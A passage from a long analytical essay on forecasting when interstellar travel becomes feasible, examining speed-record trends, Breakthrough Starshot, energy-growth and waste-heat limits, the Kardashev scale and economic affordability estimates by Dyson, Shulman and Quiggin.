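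Heller pointed out that his 19.6% agrees with the 20% planned by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sails to Alpha Centauri with lasers. His figure is 4.3 light-years divided by the 22-year limit, which depends entirely on the growth rate, so the agreement is not evidence for the project's design. With Kennedy's 100-year doubling time, the threshold would be 3%.

The table applies Kennedy's formula to a trip to Alpha Centauri, starting from Voyager 1's speed.

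| Yearly growth in speed | Doubling time | Best wait | Trip | Total | Launch speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.72% (Heller) | 15 years | 177 years | 22 years | 199 years | 20% of *c* |
| 1.4% (Kennedy's rate, applied to speed) | 50 years | 501 years | 72 years | 573 years | 6% of *c* |
| 0.7% (Kennedy's doubling time) | 100 years | 904 years | 144 years | 1,048 years | 3% of *c* |

Heller compared his 4.72% growth rate with Kennedy's 1.4% as though both described speed, which puts the two forecasts about 370 years apart. If Kennedy's doubling time better reflects what he meant, the gap is about 850 years. Every row uses the same method, so the whole difference comes from the growth rate.

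### Where the line starts and stops

Heller tested how much his choice of endpoints mattered by halving and doubling the speeds. This changed the doubling time by only about a year, because the record is so long. He did not test the dates, and the last date is a problem.

Voyager 1 got most of its speed from Jupiter, which it passed in March 1979, and its last boost from Saturn in November 1980. It has coasted ever since, so its speed should be dated to 1980, not 2015. With that correction, top speed grows by 5.7% a year for 176 years and then stops growing. No craft launched since then is leaving the solar system faster. Extending the trend from 1980 would have predicted about 217 kilometers per second by 2026, nearly 13 times the actual figure.

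The starting point is also odd, because Trevithick's locomotive moved at a walking pace, while a fast sailing frigate in 1804 could make about 13 knots, or 6.7 meters per second. Heller's introduction starts the trend with wind-driven ships, so a frigate is a fair alternative.

| First point | Last point | Yearly growth | Arrival at Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, 1804 | Voyager 1, dated 1980 | 5.7% | 2149 |
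| Locomotive, 1804 | Voyager 1, dated 2015 | 4.7% | 2214 |
| Locomotive, 1804 | Voyager 1, dated 2026 | 4.5% | 2234 |
| Sailing frigate, 1804 | Voyager 1, dated 2015 | 3.8% | 2256 |

Voyager 1's speed is the same in all four rows, yet the arrival dates span more than a century. The second and third rows differ only because 11 more years have passed without a faster craft, which delays the arrival date by 20 years.

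NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 192 kilometers per second in December 2024, close to the 195 that Heller expected. Measured to that point, growth since 1804 is again 5.7% a year, which a defender of the trend could cite. But Parker got its speed by falling toward the Sun, and it can't go to another star. NASA used seven flybys of Venus to reduce the probe's orbital momentum so that it would fall closer. At its nearest point, it would need about 197 kilometers per second to escape the Sun, so it climbs back out, slows to about 12, and falls in again.

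If the speed record counts falls toward the Sun, it must also count earlier ones, such as that of the probe Helios 2, which reached 70 kilometers per second in 1976. With these falls included, the record grows by 6.7% a year until 1976 and by 2.1% a year afterward. Growth also slows sharply if the series leaves them out. The earlier growth seems to continue only if the series changes partway through whether it counts them.

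### A chain of different machines

The speed record for people has also stalled. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 11.1 kilometers per second on the way home from the Moon in May 1969. The Artemis II crew returned at nearly the same speed in 2026, because anything falling back from the Moon reaches about that speed. From Trevithick's locomotive to Apollo 10, the speed of the fastest travelers grew by 5.8% a year. Had it kept growing at that rate, astronauts would now be traveling at about 275 kilometers per second.

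Most of the individual records that make up the trend are also old.

| Machine | Top speed (km/h) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Train on wheels | 575 | 2007 |
| Car | 1,228 | 1997 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,530 | 1976 |
| Crewed rocket plane | 7,270 | 1967 |
| Crewed spacecraft | 39,900 | 1969, about equaled in 2026 |
| Spacecraft leaving the solar system | 61,000 | 1980 |

Each kind of machine improved quickly and then leveled off in an S-curve, and the long exponential appears only when these curves are joined end to end. Some of the leveling off was economic, as when airlines gave up supersonic flight because it cost too much, and some was physical. A chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at no more than about 4.5 kilometers per second, and at speeds far below that of light, doubling the speed a rocket gains squares the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. At that exhaust speed, the ratio is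 about 44 for a gain of 17 kilometers per second and about 1,900 for a gain of 34. Voyager 1 avoided needing such a high ratio by taking energy from Jupiter, but the speed a spacecraft can gain this way is limited by Jupiter's orbital speed, which is effectively constant.

The trend will therefore continue only if new kinds of machine appear about as often as locomotives, cars, aircraft and rockets did. Four or five new kinds in two centuries are too few to establish a rate, and the curve does not explain why any of them appeared. Solar panels, by contrast, were one product throughout, so the error rule for cost curves would understate the uncertainty here.

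Heller knew that the speed record jumps whenever a new technology arrives, and he treated the jumps as part of the growth law. He noted that people had once expected travelers to lose consciousness above running speed and aircraft to break up near the speed of sound. Those fears proved wrong, but he listed only obstacles that engineers overcame, not ones that stopped them. He wrote that he was investigating what would follow if the growth continued, not claiming that it would, and that readers should accept his numbers "with reservation".

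Kennedy had more confidence in growth. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) summarizes his argument from economic history that growth recovers from almost anything. Europe's population took until about 1600 to return to its level before the Black Death, yet within 150 years or so of the plague Europeans had better ships, credit banking and a route to America. These examples are good evidence that trade and wealth recover, but not that speed increases with them. Wealth grew over those centuries while the fastest way to cross land was still on a horse, so a forecast of economic growth is not enough to predict speed.

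Kennedy also thought a leap in travel technology big enough to justify waiting for it was unlikely, because innovations result from overall growth and do not change its rate. Starshot would have been such a leap. Its planned speed was about a thousand times what Heller's line gives for 2040, and Heller calculated that it would have saved about 150 years of ordinary growth.

### What happened to Breakthrough Starshot

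The investor Yuri Milner announced Starshot in April 2016 and pledged $100 million toward a proof of concept. An array of lasers on Earth would shine 100 gigawatts on a sail about four meters wide and a gram in weight. The sail and its tiny payload would reach 20% of the speed of light within ten minutes and fly past Alpha Centauri about two decades later. Because the lasers stay on Earth, the probe would not have to carry the fuel that keeps rockets from reaching such speeds.

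Heller gave Starshot's nominal launch date as about 2040. He calculated that if Starshot worked by 2062 and then improved at the historical rate, probes could reach the ten nearest bright star systems by 2117. The best time to leave for Sirius would be 13 years after the first launches, and the best time to leave for 70 Ophiuchi, which is 16.6 light-years away, would be 25 years after.

The project stopped long before building anything of the kind. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* quotes its director, Pete Worden, as saying it is on hold. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose roadmap inspired it, estimates it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. James Benford, who led the project's sail team, calls that figure absurd in *Starshot is a success part I* (2026) and puts the spending at $25 million. He has a stake in the project's reputation,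 but he also saw far more of its work than most of its critics did. Both figures are well short of the pledge.

Benford's main point is that Starshot paused in 2024 and nobody has canceled it. In the first phase, researchers looked for anything that would make the plan impossible and found nothing. Scientific American's reporter came to much the same conclusion about the basic plan. Both accounts support the claim that a laser-driven probe is feasible, but neither helps predict when one will launch. Benford puts the proposed solutions at level 2 on NASA's nine-level technology scale, which means they are concepts that still need experiments. Researchers have combined the beams of tens of lasers in a laboratory and assembled sail material at the scale of millimeters.

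The expected launch date has also slipped. Milner had hoped to launch within about 20 years, but Lubin now says it will take 30 to 50 years of very hard work, which puts the launch between 2055 and 2075.

Much depends on the price of lasers, which is about $100 per watt. At that price, a 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion. Kelvin Long, an engineer on the project, thinks the price has to fall to between 1 and 5 cents per watt. The engineer Mason Peck expects it to fall in line with Moore's law. If lasers got cheaper as fast as solar panels have, by about 11% a year, reaching Long's target would take 63 to 77 years. To reach it in 40 years, the price would have to fall by 17% to 21% a year.

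Some work on lightsails continues. Williams (2026), in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, describes two small experiments by engineering students, and lists the laser system and a sail that can survive the trip among the remaining hurdles. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, reports a new ultrathin sail material but adds that nobody has built a craft able to make the journey.

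### Waiting for somebody else to build it

Edwin Turner, a Princeton astrophysicist who joined Starshot at the start, explains the pause in terms that resemble the incentive trap. Medieval builders could spend 200 years on a cathedral because their methods hardly changed. Technology now changes so fast, he says, that nothing people did 200 years ago would help with a modern project, and Starshot's leaders may have decided to leave the job to later generations. A conversation between Turner and Heller prompted the 2017 paper.

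In the wait calculation, progress continues while the traveler waits. Readers of Centauri Dreams objected in 2006 that if everybody waits, progress stops. One of them had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982, and a $400 home computer could later do it in under two hours. He would have gained by waiting, but only because other people kept buying slow computers in the meantime. Waiting works if speed rises with time, as in Moore's law, but not if it rises with the number of probes built, as in Wright's law, because then somebody has to build the slower probes. This is a bigger problem for an interstellar laser, which has few other buyers, than it was for computers, which had millions.

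Kennedy replied in the same discussion that his readers had missed the point. His calculation was meant for rival groups racing to settle the same planet, who could lose by leaving at the wrong time, and he was not advising people to stay at home. He had also argued in the original paper that leaving earlier may be better if growth slows. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013) later recommended that Project Icarus, a study of an interstellar probe, drop the robotic version and start developing a crewed colonizing mission immediately. This is consistent with a late departure, since the development makes the later ship faster.

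Fermi Explorer, a nonprofit mission announced in September 2026, would launch despite the trap, sending a small probe toward Alpha Centauri before the end of 2029 for less than $15 million. According to Space Daily's *A newly formed nonprofit plans to launch the first spacecraft deliberately targeted* (2026), the probe would use existing solar-powered ion engines, which push gently for years. It would spend about 13 years looping near the Sun to build up speed, then coast at 23.6 kilometers per second for about 77,500 years. The organizers are still raising money and have not chosen a launch.

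By Kennedy's rule, leaving now on a 77,500-year trip gives the earliest arrival only if speeds grow by less than about 0.001% a year. However, Space Daily bases the mission's claim to be historic on its launch, and a faster probe overtaking it would not change that. The mission is also cheap enough that it would do little to prevent a faster one later. Launching early is a serious problem only when it uses up the money for the next probe.

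The formula also leaves out the motion of stars, which matters on a trip this long. At its planned speed, the probe could cover today's distance to Alpha Centauri in about 54,500 years, but the system will be about six light-years away by the time the probe arrives. The stars' motion hardly affects a wait of 200 years.

If Fermi Explorer flies as planned, it will be the first craft to leave the solar system faster than Voyager 1, which travels at 17 kilometers per second (Centauri Dreams, *Fermi Explorer*). It would begin its coast in about 2043, and the speed of the fastest outbound craft would by then have grown by about 0.5% a year since 1980. That is less than Kennedy's slower rate and about a ninth of Heller's.

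## Growth in energy use and its physical limits

Every way of reaching another star takes energy, and energy use is a better series to extrapolate than top speed. The speed record depends on a handful of machines, while the world uses energy every year and statisticians have measured it for decades. Marc Millis, who once ran NASA's research on breakthrough propulsion, used those measurements in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions*, first presented in 2010, to estimate when humanity could launch a minimal colony ship and a probe to Alpha Centauri.

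### Millis's calculation

1. **Growth.** World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, and the yearly figures had a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. In 2007 the world produced energy at an average rate of 1.6 × 10¹³ watts.
2. **Share.** Millis compared the energy of Space Shuttle launches with all the energy the United States used. The share peaked in 1985 at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.3 joules in every million. He assumed that the whole world would one day spend that share on an interstellar mission for one year.
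3. **Mission energy.** The ship carries 500 people at 50 tonnes each and leaves at 42 kilometers per second, just enough to escape the Sun from the Earth's distance. It has no destination. Its kinetic energy is 2.3 × 10¹⁶ joules. The probe weighs 10 tonnes and reaches Alpha Centauri in 71 years, and its data take four more years to come back. It must stop there, because at 6% of the speed of light it would otherwise spend less than five hours near its target. Speeding up and stopping take 3.3 × 10¹⁸ joules.
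4. **Date.** Dividing each energy by the number of seconds in a year and by the share gives the world power level *P* at which the mission becomes possible. The year follows from the growth rate:

year = 2007 + ln(*P*/*P*₂₀₀₇)/ln(1.0189)

The ship requires world power use to reach 5.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, 34 times the 2007 level. At 1.89% growth a year, that takes 189 years, until 2196. The probe requires 8.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 5,000 times the 2007 level, a level reached in 2463 at the same growth rate. The probe becomes possible later, although it is 2,500 times lighter, because it travels more than 400 times as fast and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

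Both dates assume a perfect engine that turns all its energy into motion. Millis also tried a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3% of the speed of light, which delayed the ship's launch to 2482 and the probe's to 2566. The ship's long delay comes mostly from a poor choice of engine, because such a fast exhaust wastes energy on a slow ship. A rocket with an exhaust speed of about 26 kilometers per second would need only about 1.5 times the ship's kinetic energy, which would delay the launch by 23 years instead of 286.

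### How much depends on the share

The world already uses enough energy for both missions. At the current rate of about 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) a year, the ship's kinetic energy equals about 20 minutes of world energy use, and the probe's equals about two days. Millis's dates are therefore the years in which 1.3 millionths of the world's energy becomes enough, and they depend heavily on how he set that share.

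He chose 1985 because he wanted the earliest possible dates. The Shuttle flew nine times that year, more than in any other, and after the Challenger disaster the following January it did not fly again until September 1988. Using the average share for 1981 to 2007, which was less than half the 1985 share, delays both missions by 46 years.

The one-year limit matters even more. By Millis's own formula, if people put aside the same share of energy for the ten years before launch, the ship could leave in 2077 and the probe in 2344, about 119 years earlier in each case. Millis thought that spreading the energy over several years would change the dates by only a few years. Separately, the ship could leave about a century earlier by using the Earth's motion. The Earth already carries it around the Sun at 30 kilometers per second, so a launch in that direction needs only about 16.6 kilometers per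 second from the ground.

These corrections don't make the ship likely in the 2070s, since nobody has yet built a sealed habitat that works. They do weaken one piece of support Millis offered, which was that a 1982 study based on speed and Dyson's 1968 estimate based on economics had also put the first interstellar mission about two centuries away. Millis's figure for the ship can move by a century when one input changes, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. The agreement also doesn't extend to his probe, which would arrive in about 2534, whereas Heller's speed trend implies that a much lighter probe would pass the same star in 2214.

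### The range around 2196

Millis gave a range of 2106 to 4220 for the ship. He got the early date by adding 1.73 percentage points to his growth rate and the late date by subtracting them, which leaves 0.16%. But 1.73 points is how much growth in a single year typically differs from the average. Growth could average 0.16% for 2,200 years only if it were poor in nearly every year.

A long forecast depends on how far the true average might be from 1.89%. This is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. Here it is 1.73/√27, or 0.33 percentage points. Growth one standard error above the average, at 2.22%, puts the ship in 2168, and growth one standard error below, at 1.56%, puts it in 2236. By the error rule for cost curves, random shocks in future years would add only a few years at each end of this range.

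This range is too narrow because, like the cost-curve ranges, it assumes that the average never changes, when other periods have had different averages. Mullan and Haqq-Misra fitted two of the rates below in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018). The others come from Millis and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Each row applies Millis's formula from 2007.

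| Period | World energy growth per year | Ship | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–2015 | 2.6% | 2145 | 2339 |
| Past 75 years | 2.4% | 2156 | 2367 |
| 1975–2015 | 2.0% | 2186 | 2438 |
| 1980–2007 (Millis) | 1.89% | 2196 | 2463 |
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 2261 | 2621 |

The first two rows give a date for the ship earlier than the narrow range allows, and the last row gives a later one. The last decade alone doesn't prove that the trend has changed. It includes a 4.3% fall in 2020, during the pandemic, and a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so the 1.4% figure could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from historians of energy, who can explain why growth changed. According to the Energy Institute, growth was slower for two decades after the oil shocks of the 1970s and then rose steeply as China industrialized. Millis's 27 years of data cover parts of both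 periods, but they could not show which kind of period would come next.

The recent growth rate also depends on how statisticians count energy. They count coal by the heat it releases and solar power by the electricity it produces, so a country that replaces coal with solar appears to use less energy even if its people get as much useful energy as before. Useful energy has therefore probably grown faster than 1.4%.

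Extrapolating from a short boom gives much worse results. In 1975 the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner forecast the limits to human growth using a growth rate of 7% a year, which he took from Western economies in a period of strong expansion. At that rate world energy use would have risen about fifteenfold by 2015, but it only roughly doubled.

### Waste heat

In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Tom Murphy asked what would happen if the trend continued. US energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3%, which makes energy use grow about tenfold every century, and applied it to the whole world. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all land would supply about 7,000 terawatts. In the full essay, reprinted as Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), demand reaches that level after 275 years. Panels with 100% efficiency covering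 both land and sea would meet demand until year 400.

After that, further growth would need a source such as nuclear fusion, and its heat would be added to the heat of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however efficient their machines are. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people release power *P* on a planet that absorbs sunlight at a rate *S*, the temperature settles at

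*T* = *T*₀(1 + *P*/*S*)^(1/4)

For the Earth, *T*₀ is about 288 kelvin (15°C) and *S* is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The table starts from 18 terawatts, the figure Murphy used in his 2022 update of the calculation, and leaves out greenhouse warming.

| Years of 2.3% growth | Energy use compared with today | Warming from waste heat | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times | 0.1°C | 15°C |
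| 200 | 100 times | 1°C | 16°C |
| 300 | 1,000 times | 10°C | 25°C |
| 400 | 10,000 times | 74°C | 89°C |

The surface reaches the boiling point of water after about 413 years, which matches the "just beyond 400 years" UC San Diego reports from Murphy's update. Almost all the warming comes in the last century and a half, so people would get little warning from the temperature.

Warming would endanger people long before the water boiled. Mullan and Haqq-Misra set the limit at 12°C of warming, beyond which heat stress would make most of the planet dangerous for humans. Energy use of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would cause that much warming, and the world would reach it in 2370 at 2% annual growth or in 2290 at 2.6%. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a stricter threshold of 6°C, because a rapid rise of that size might be enough to collapse global biodiversity. At 1% annual growth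 from 1800, an Earth-like planet would cross that threshold in just under 1,000 years.

Several methods could delay the limit, but exponential growth would soon overtake them. Solar power adds heat only where dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. According to Mullan and Haqq-Misra, this would postpone the 12°C limit by 40 to 60 years. Panels no darker than the ground would add no heat, but they would cover the entire Earth between 2350 and 2460. Engineers could also block sunlight with mirrors or dust. If they blocked all of it, leaving the Earth warmed only by its machines, growth at 2.3% could continue for about 75 years past the 12°C limit.

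Murphy called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and expected energy growth to slow as population levels off. He claimed only that growth at historical rates has to stop within a few centuries, and physics supports that claim for energy released on Earth.

### Beckstead's replies

Beckstead, who was relying on energy growth to make interstellar trips feasible, made two replies to Murphy. The first was that energy use could rise a hundredfold before waste heat became a problem. He took this figure from Murphy's graph, and the table supports it. Waste heat would then warm the Earth by about 1°C, roughly as much as greenhouse gases have so far, and this would add to their warming. A hundredfold increase is also more than enough for the trips he had in mind. Sending Stross's capsule would take as much energy as the world now uses in a little over a day, or would use in less than 20 minutes after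 such an increase.

His second reply was that a ship could set out from interplanetary space, where its engines would not heat the Earth. This is true, but one mission uses too little energy to heat the Earth much. The problem is heat from the rest of the economy, whose growth is supposed to make the mission cheap. Launching from space helps only if most of the world's energy use moves off the planet too.

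Millis's two missions fall on opposite sides of this line. The ship requires a world that uses 34 times as much energy as in 2007, which would warm the Earth by about 0.3°C. The probe requires 5,000 times as much, which would warm the Earth by about 40°C by 2463 if people released all of it there. If energy use on the Earth stops growing at 100 times the 2007 level, the trend can continue until 2463 only if about 98% of energy use is off the Earth by then. So a forecaster can't use the energy trend as independent evidence that people will build large industries in space, because the trend can continue beyond the next few centuries only if they do.

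Industry would also have to move to space quickly. Once energy use on the ground had reached its ceiling, growth of 2.3% a year would put half of all energy use in space within about 30 years and 90% within a century. Balbi and Lingam point out that making another planet habitable might take up to 100,000 years with current abilities, so new energy users would have to be machines or live in built habitats.

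### The Kardashev scale

Writers on this subject often measure progress with a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying extraterrestrial civilizations. A Type I civilization commands the energy of its planet, a Type II that of its star, and a Type III that of its galaxy. A later version gives a continuous level:

*K* = (1/10) log₁₀(*P*/10⁶ watts)

Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at 0.73. A constant growth rate implies a date for reaching each type, although the thresholds vary somewhat. Murphy didn't use Kardashev's labels, so his column gives the years in which energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, the output of the Sun and the output of the galaxy.

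| Type | Millis (1.89%) | Murphy (2.3%) | Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2390 | about 2410 | 2260 |
| II | 3652 | about 3360 | 3140 |
| III | 5007 | about 4460 | 4030 |

Waste heat limits a civilization that stays on one planet to roughly Type I, since the 12°C limit corresponds to a level of 1.03. Balbi and Lingam put the ceiling lower, at 0.85 to 0.9, apparently because of an error in units. A level of 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, which by their own heat equation would warm the Earth by only about 0.6°C. With sunlight in watts per square meter, their formula gives nearly 1.2. They are right that the ceiling does not depend on how fast energy use grows, which affects only when a civilization reaches it.

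The Type III dates are impossible because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and nobody who leaves the Earth now can be more than about 2,000 light-years away by 4030.

### The limit set by the speed of light

Suppose a civilization spreads outward in all directions and uses the same amount of energy, on average, in every cubic light-year it settles. Its energy use is then proportional to the volume of a sphere of radius *r*. When the edge moves outward at speed *v*, the volume grows at a yearly rate of

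3*v*/*r*

The volume of a sphere whose radius *r* increases at speed *v* grows at a rate of 3*v*/*r*, because volume depends on the cube of the radius. This rate falls as the sphere gets bigger, so a civilization expanding at speed *v* can sustain growth at a rate *g* only until the radius reaches 3*v*/*g*. With *v* equal to the speed of light and *g* at Millis's 1.89% a year, the limit is about 160 light-years. After another thousand years of expansion at light speed, growth would fall to 0.26% a year.

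A sphere of that radius holds roughly 70,000 stars. At 1.89% a year, energy use grows 70,000-fold in about 600 years. If people were using the Sun's entire output in 3652, as Millis's trend implies, they would reach the light-speed limit by about 4250.

Real ships would reach this limit much sooner. At a tenth of the speed of light, the limiting radius is 16 light-years. At less than 2.7% of the speed of light, it is smaller than the distance to Alpha Centauri, so settling other stars could never keep energy use growing at 1.89%. Dyson's faster bomb-driven ship is below that speed, since it would cruise at about 1.7% of the speed of light if it had to stop. Such ships could still carry people to other stars, but growth at 1.89% would already have ended at home.

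Von Hoerner applied the same reasoning to population in 1975. He calculated that if population grew 2% a year, settlers would have to move at light speed by about 2500, at a radius of about 50 parsecs (160 light-years). Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation with growth of 0.87% to 1.23% a year. With slower growth, settlers would reach the limit later, between 2900 and 3400, and farther out, at 70 to 100 parsecs (about 230 to 330 light-years). By then they would have filled a volume containing on the order of 100,000 Earth-like worlds. When Mullan and Haqq-Misra used demographers' projections, in which population growth keeps slowing, the limit moved tens of thousands of years into the future or disappeared.

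### What a limit adds to a trend forecast

A physical limit sets the latest date at which a trend can end, but the trend can end at any time before then. Energy use on the Earth can't grow at 2.3% a year for much more than 300 years, and that conclusion is far more secure than any forecast made by fitting a curve. However, energy trends have often slowed for reasons unrelated to waste heat or the speed of light.

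Murphy's starting point, US energy use, is an example. It had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, but from 2015 to 2025 it grew by 0.2% a year, while energy use in the European Union fell by 1.1% a year. Waste heat did not cause either slowdown, since it adds only about 0.04 watts per square meter to the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. The slowdown may not last. US energy use rose by 2.2% in 2025, and the Energy Institute gives new data centers as one reason why electricity demand is growing faster.

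Mullan and Haqq-Misra also drew an S-curve through the world's energy use since 1850. It levels off at 6.3 × 10¹³ watts, a little over three times the present level. They chose that ceiling arbitrarily, as an illustration, but the curve fits the record adequately and never comes near the heat limit. If a world on this curve set aside Millis's share of its energy, 1.3 millionths, it would need about nine years to launch the ship and nearly 1,300 years to launch the probe. Launching the probe after a single year would take about 0.16% of that year's energy, some 1,300 times the Shuttle's share in its busiest year.

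## Economic growth and when starships become affordable

In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), Freeman Dyson estimated when humanity could afford a starship. He put the price of the faster of his two bomb-driven ships at about $100 billion, for a payload of 10,000 tons. The United States produced only a few times that much in a year, so he thought nobody sane would build one yet. But the country was already building Saturn V Moon rockets at about $100 million each. Dyson presumed that the human race would either destroy itself or keep growing economically at about 4% a year. At that rate, output would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and a $100 billion ship would be no more of a burden than a Saturn V was in 1968. He predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin then.

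At exactly 4% a year, a thousandfold increase takes ln(1000)/ln(1.04), or 176 years, which Dyson rounded up.

The price is the least reliable input. Dyson's table lists the fuel alone at about $60 billion, which leaves $40 billion for the casings and triggers of 300,000 hydrogen bombs, the ship, and everything the colonists take with them. He also held the price fixed while the economy grew. When workers produce more, their wages rise, so the labor to build a ship gets more expensive unless shipbuilders become more productive at the same pace.

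### Growth since 1968

Dyson's growth rate was reasonable given the data he had. According to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, which gives official US data, output grew by an average of 3.8% a year from 1929 to 1968, a period that includes the Depression and the Second World War. The average was 4.2% from 1950 to 1968, then fell to 2.7% from 1968 to 2025.

| Yearly growth | Wait for a thousandfold increase | Date, counting from 1968 | US output in 2025, compared with 1968 |
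|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Dyson) | 176 years | 2144 | 9.4 times |
| 3% | 234 years | 2202 | 5.4 times |
| 2.7% (actual, 1968–2025) | 257 years | 2225 | 4.6 times |
| 2% | 349 years | 2317 | 3.1 times |

The US economy is about half the size it would be if it had grown at the rate Dyson assumed. If it keeps growing at 2.7%, it will reach his threshold in about 200 years, the same wait he predicted in 1968. If it grows at 2.1%, its average rate since 2000, it will get there in 2280.

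A careful forecaster in 1968 could have allowed for slower growth. Growth had varied so much from year to year that the standard error of the 39-year average was about 1.1 percentage points, and later growth averaged almost exactly that much less. Errors of this size are common, and this one delays the first voyage by 81 years.

Part of the growth also came from having more people. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) estimates that US output per head grew 2% a year from 1950 to 2015 and about 1.6% a year over a longer record starting around 1800. If the US population stopped growing and output per head kept rising at 1.6%, a thousandfold increase in total output would take 435 years.

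### What counts as affordable

Dyson's standard for affordability was a Saturn V's share of US output, less than 0.02% by his figures. Richard Obousy of Project Icarus, the interstellar probe study, used a much looser standard, calling a starship affordable once its price fell to 1% of a year's output. Centauri Dreams' *Costs of an Interstellar Probe* (2010) reports most of the dates below, and the third and fifth rows come from the same calculation.

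| Ship and price | Who pays | Yearly growth | Year when the price is 1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's ship, $650 billion in 2010 dollars | United States | 2% | 2085 |
| Cheaper version of Daedalus, $20 trillion | World | 4% | 2099 |
| Cheaper version of Daedalus, $20 trillion | World | 2% | 2186 |
| Daedalus, a British design for a fusion probe, $100 trillion | World | 2% | 2268 |
| Dyson's ship, $650 billion in 2010 dollars | World | 2% | about 2013 |

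The Daedalus price was in 1978 dollars, but Obousy's date seems to treat it as 2010 dollars. Correcting for inflation would make the date about 60 years later.

By Obousy's standard, the world has been able to afford Dyson's ship for more than a decade, but nobody has started building one. At 2% growth, switching from Obousy's standard to Dyson's moves the date when the ship becomes affordable by about 200 years, so the choice of standard matters as much as the growth rate. Dyson's standard isn't reliable either. He wrote of the Saturn V program that "It may be foolish but we are doing it anyhow", but the United States last flew the rocket in 1973, even though 19% economic growth since 1968 had made it easier to afford.

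### Two estimates without endless growth

Both of these dates depend on growth continuing for a century or more. In a 2012 thought experiment on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman asked what the world could do if technology stayed at roughly its current level and existing methods spread as far as they could.

| Change | Effect on world output | Effect on research spending |
|---|---|---|
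| Everyone produces as much as a Swede, and the world spends Sweden's share (3.62%) on research | 3.4 times | 7.8 times |
| Population grows eightfold, to 56 billion, on a mostly vegetarian diet | 8 times | 8 times |
| Better upbringing and genetic selection double average income | 2 times | 2 times |
| All of these | 55 times | 124 times |

Shulman concluded that research spending could rise more than a hundredfold. He added that even slow progress has a long time to work, because the Earth has about a billion years before changes in the Sun ruin it. He was arguing against the claim that interstellar colonization is physically possible but will almost certainly never happen, even in a million years.

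By Shulman's figures, a world that invented nothing new could nearly reach Dyson's threshold if all of it acted together. US output in 1968 was about $4.7 trillion in 2011 dollars, which puts the threshold at about $4,700 trillion. Shulman started from world output of $80 trillion in 2011, and multiplying it by 55 gives about $4,400 trillion.

The doubling from upbringing and genetics is the most doubtful step. Shulman noted that some of the extra income people earn through intelligence and education comes at other people's expense, so the gains would not add up across a whole population. Without that doubling, the total is about half the threshold. Another problem is the eightfold increase in population, because he assumed that people would keep having children until the price of food stopped them, which would leave them little money for starships. He also acknowledged that populations in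 rich countries were shrinking.

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached the opposite conclusion by scaling up the cost of the Apollo program. In *The arithmetic of interstellar travel*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber (John Q, 2013), he took Apollo's cost as $100 billion for putting 12 people on the Moon, about one light-second away. At that rate, sending 10,000 colonists the same distance would cost roughly $100 trillion. He then multiplied by the distance to two then newly discovered planets 1,200 light-years away, and got a total about equal to world output at the time sustained for the age of the universe.

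By the same method, sending 10,000 people to Alpha Centauri would cost about 10²² dollars, more than three billion times the price of Dyson's slower ship, which was meant to carry 20,000. Nearly all of the gap comes from scaling cost with distance. Quiggin's readers objected that leaving the Earth takes most of the energy and that a ship in space coasts without using fuel. One reader remarked that by this logic the Pioneer probes, launched in the early 1970s, get more expensive every year.

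The readers were right about distance, but the cost per person is harder to dismiss. Apollo spent about $8 billion on each person who walked on the Moon. At that rate, 10,000 colonists would cost about $83 trillion, more than the world produced in 2013. Launch prices have fallen since Apollo, but nobody has shown that the cost of keeping people alive away from Earth will fall as far. Quiggin also argued that a civilization able to live between the stars for thousands of years would not need planets, an objection that no amount of economic growth would resolve.

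### A century of data or ten thousand years

Dyson had a few decades of data, and on that scale growth looks steady. Over thousands of years it speeds up. The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC, and Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. His preferred version, which allows a slow or a sudden change between periods, gives these figures:

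| Period | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

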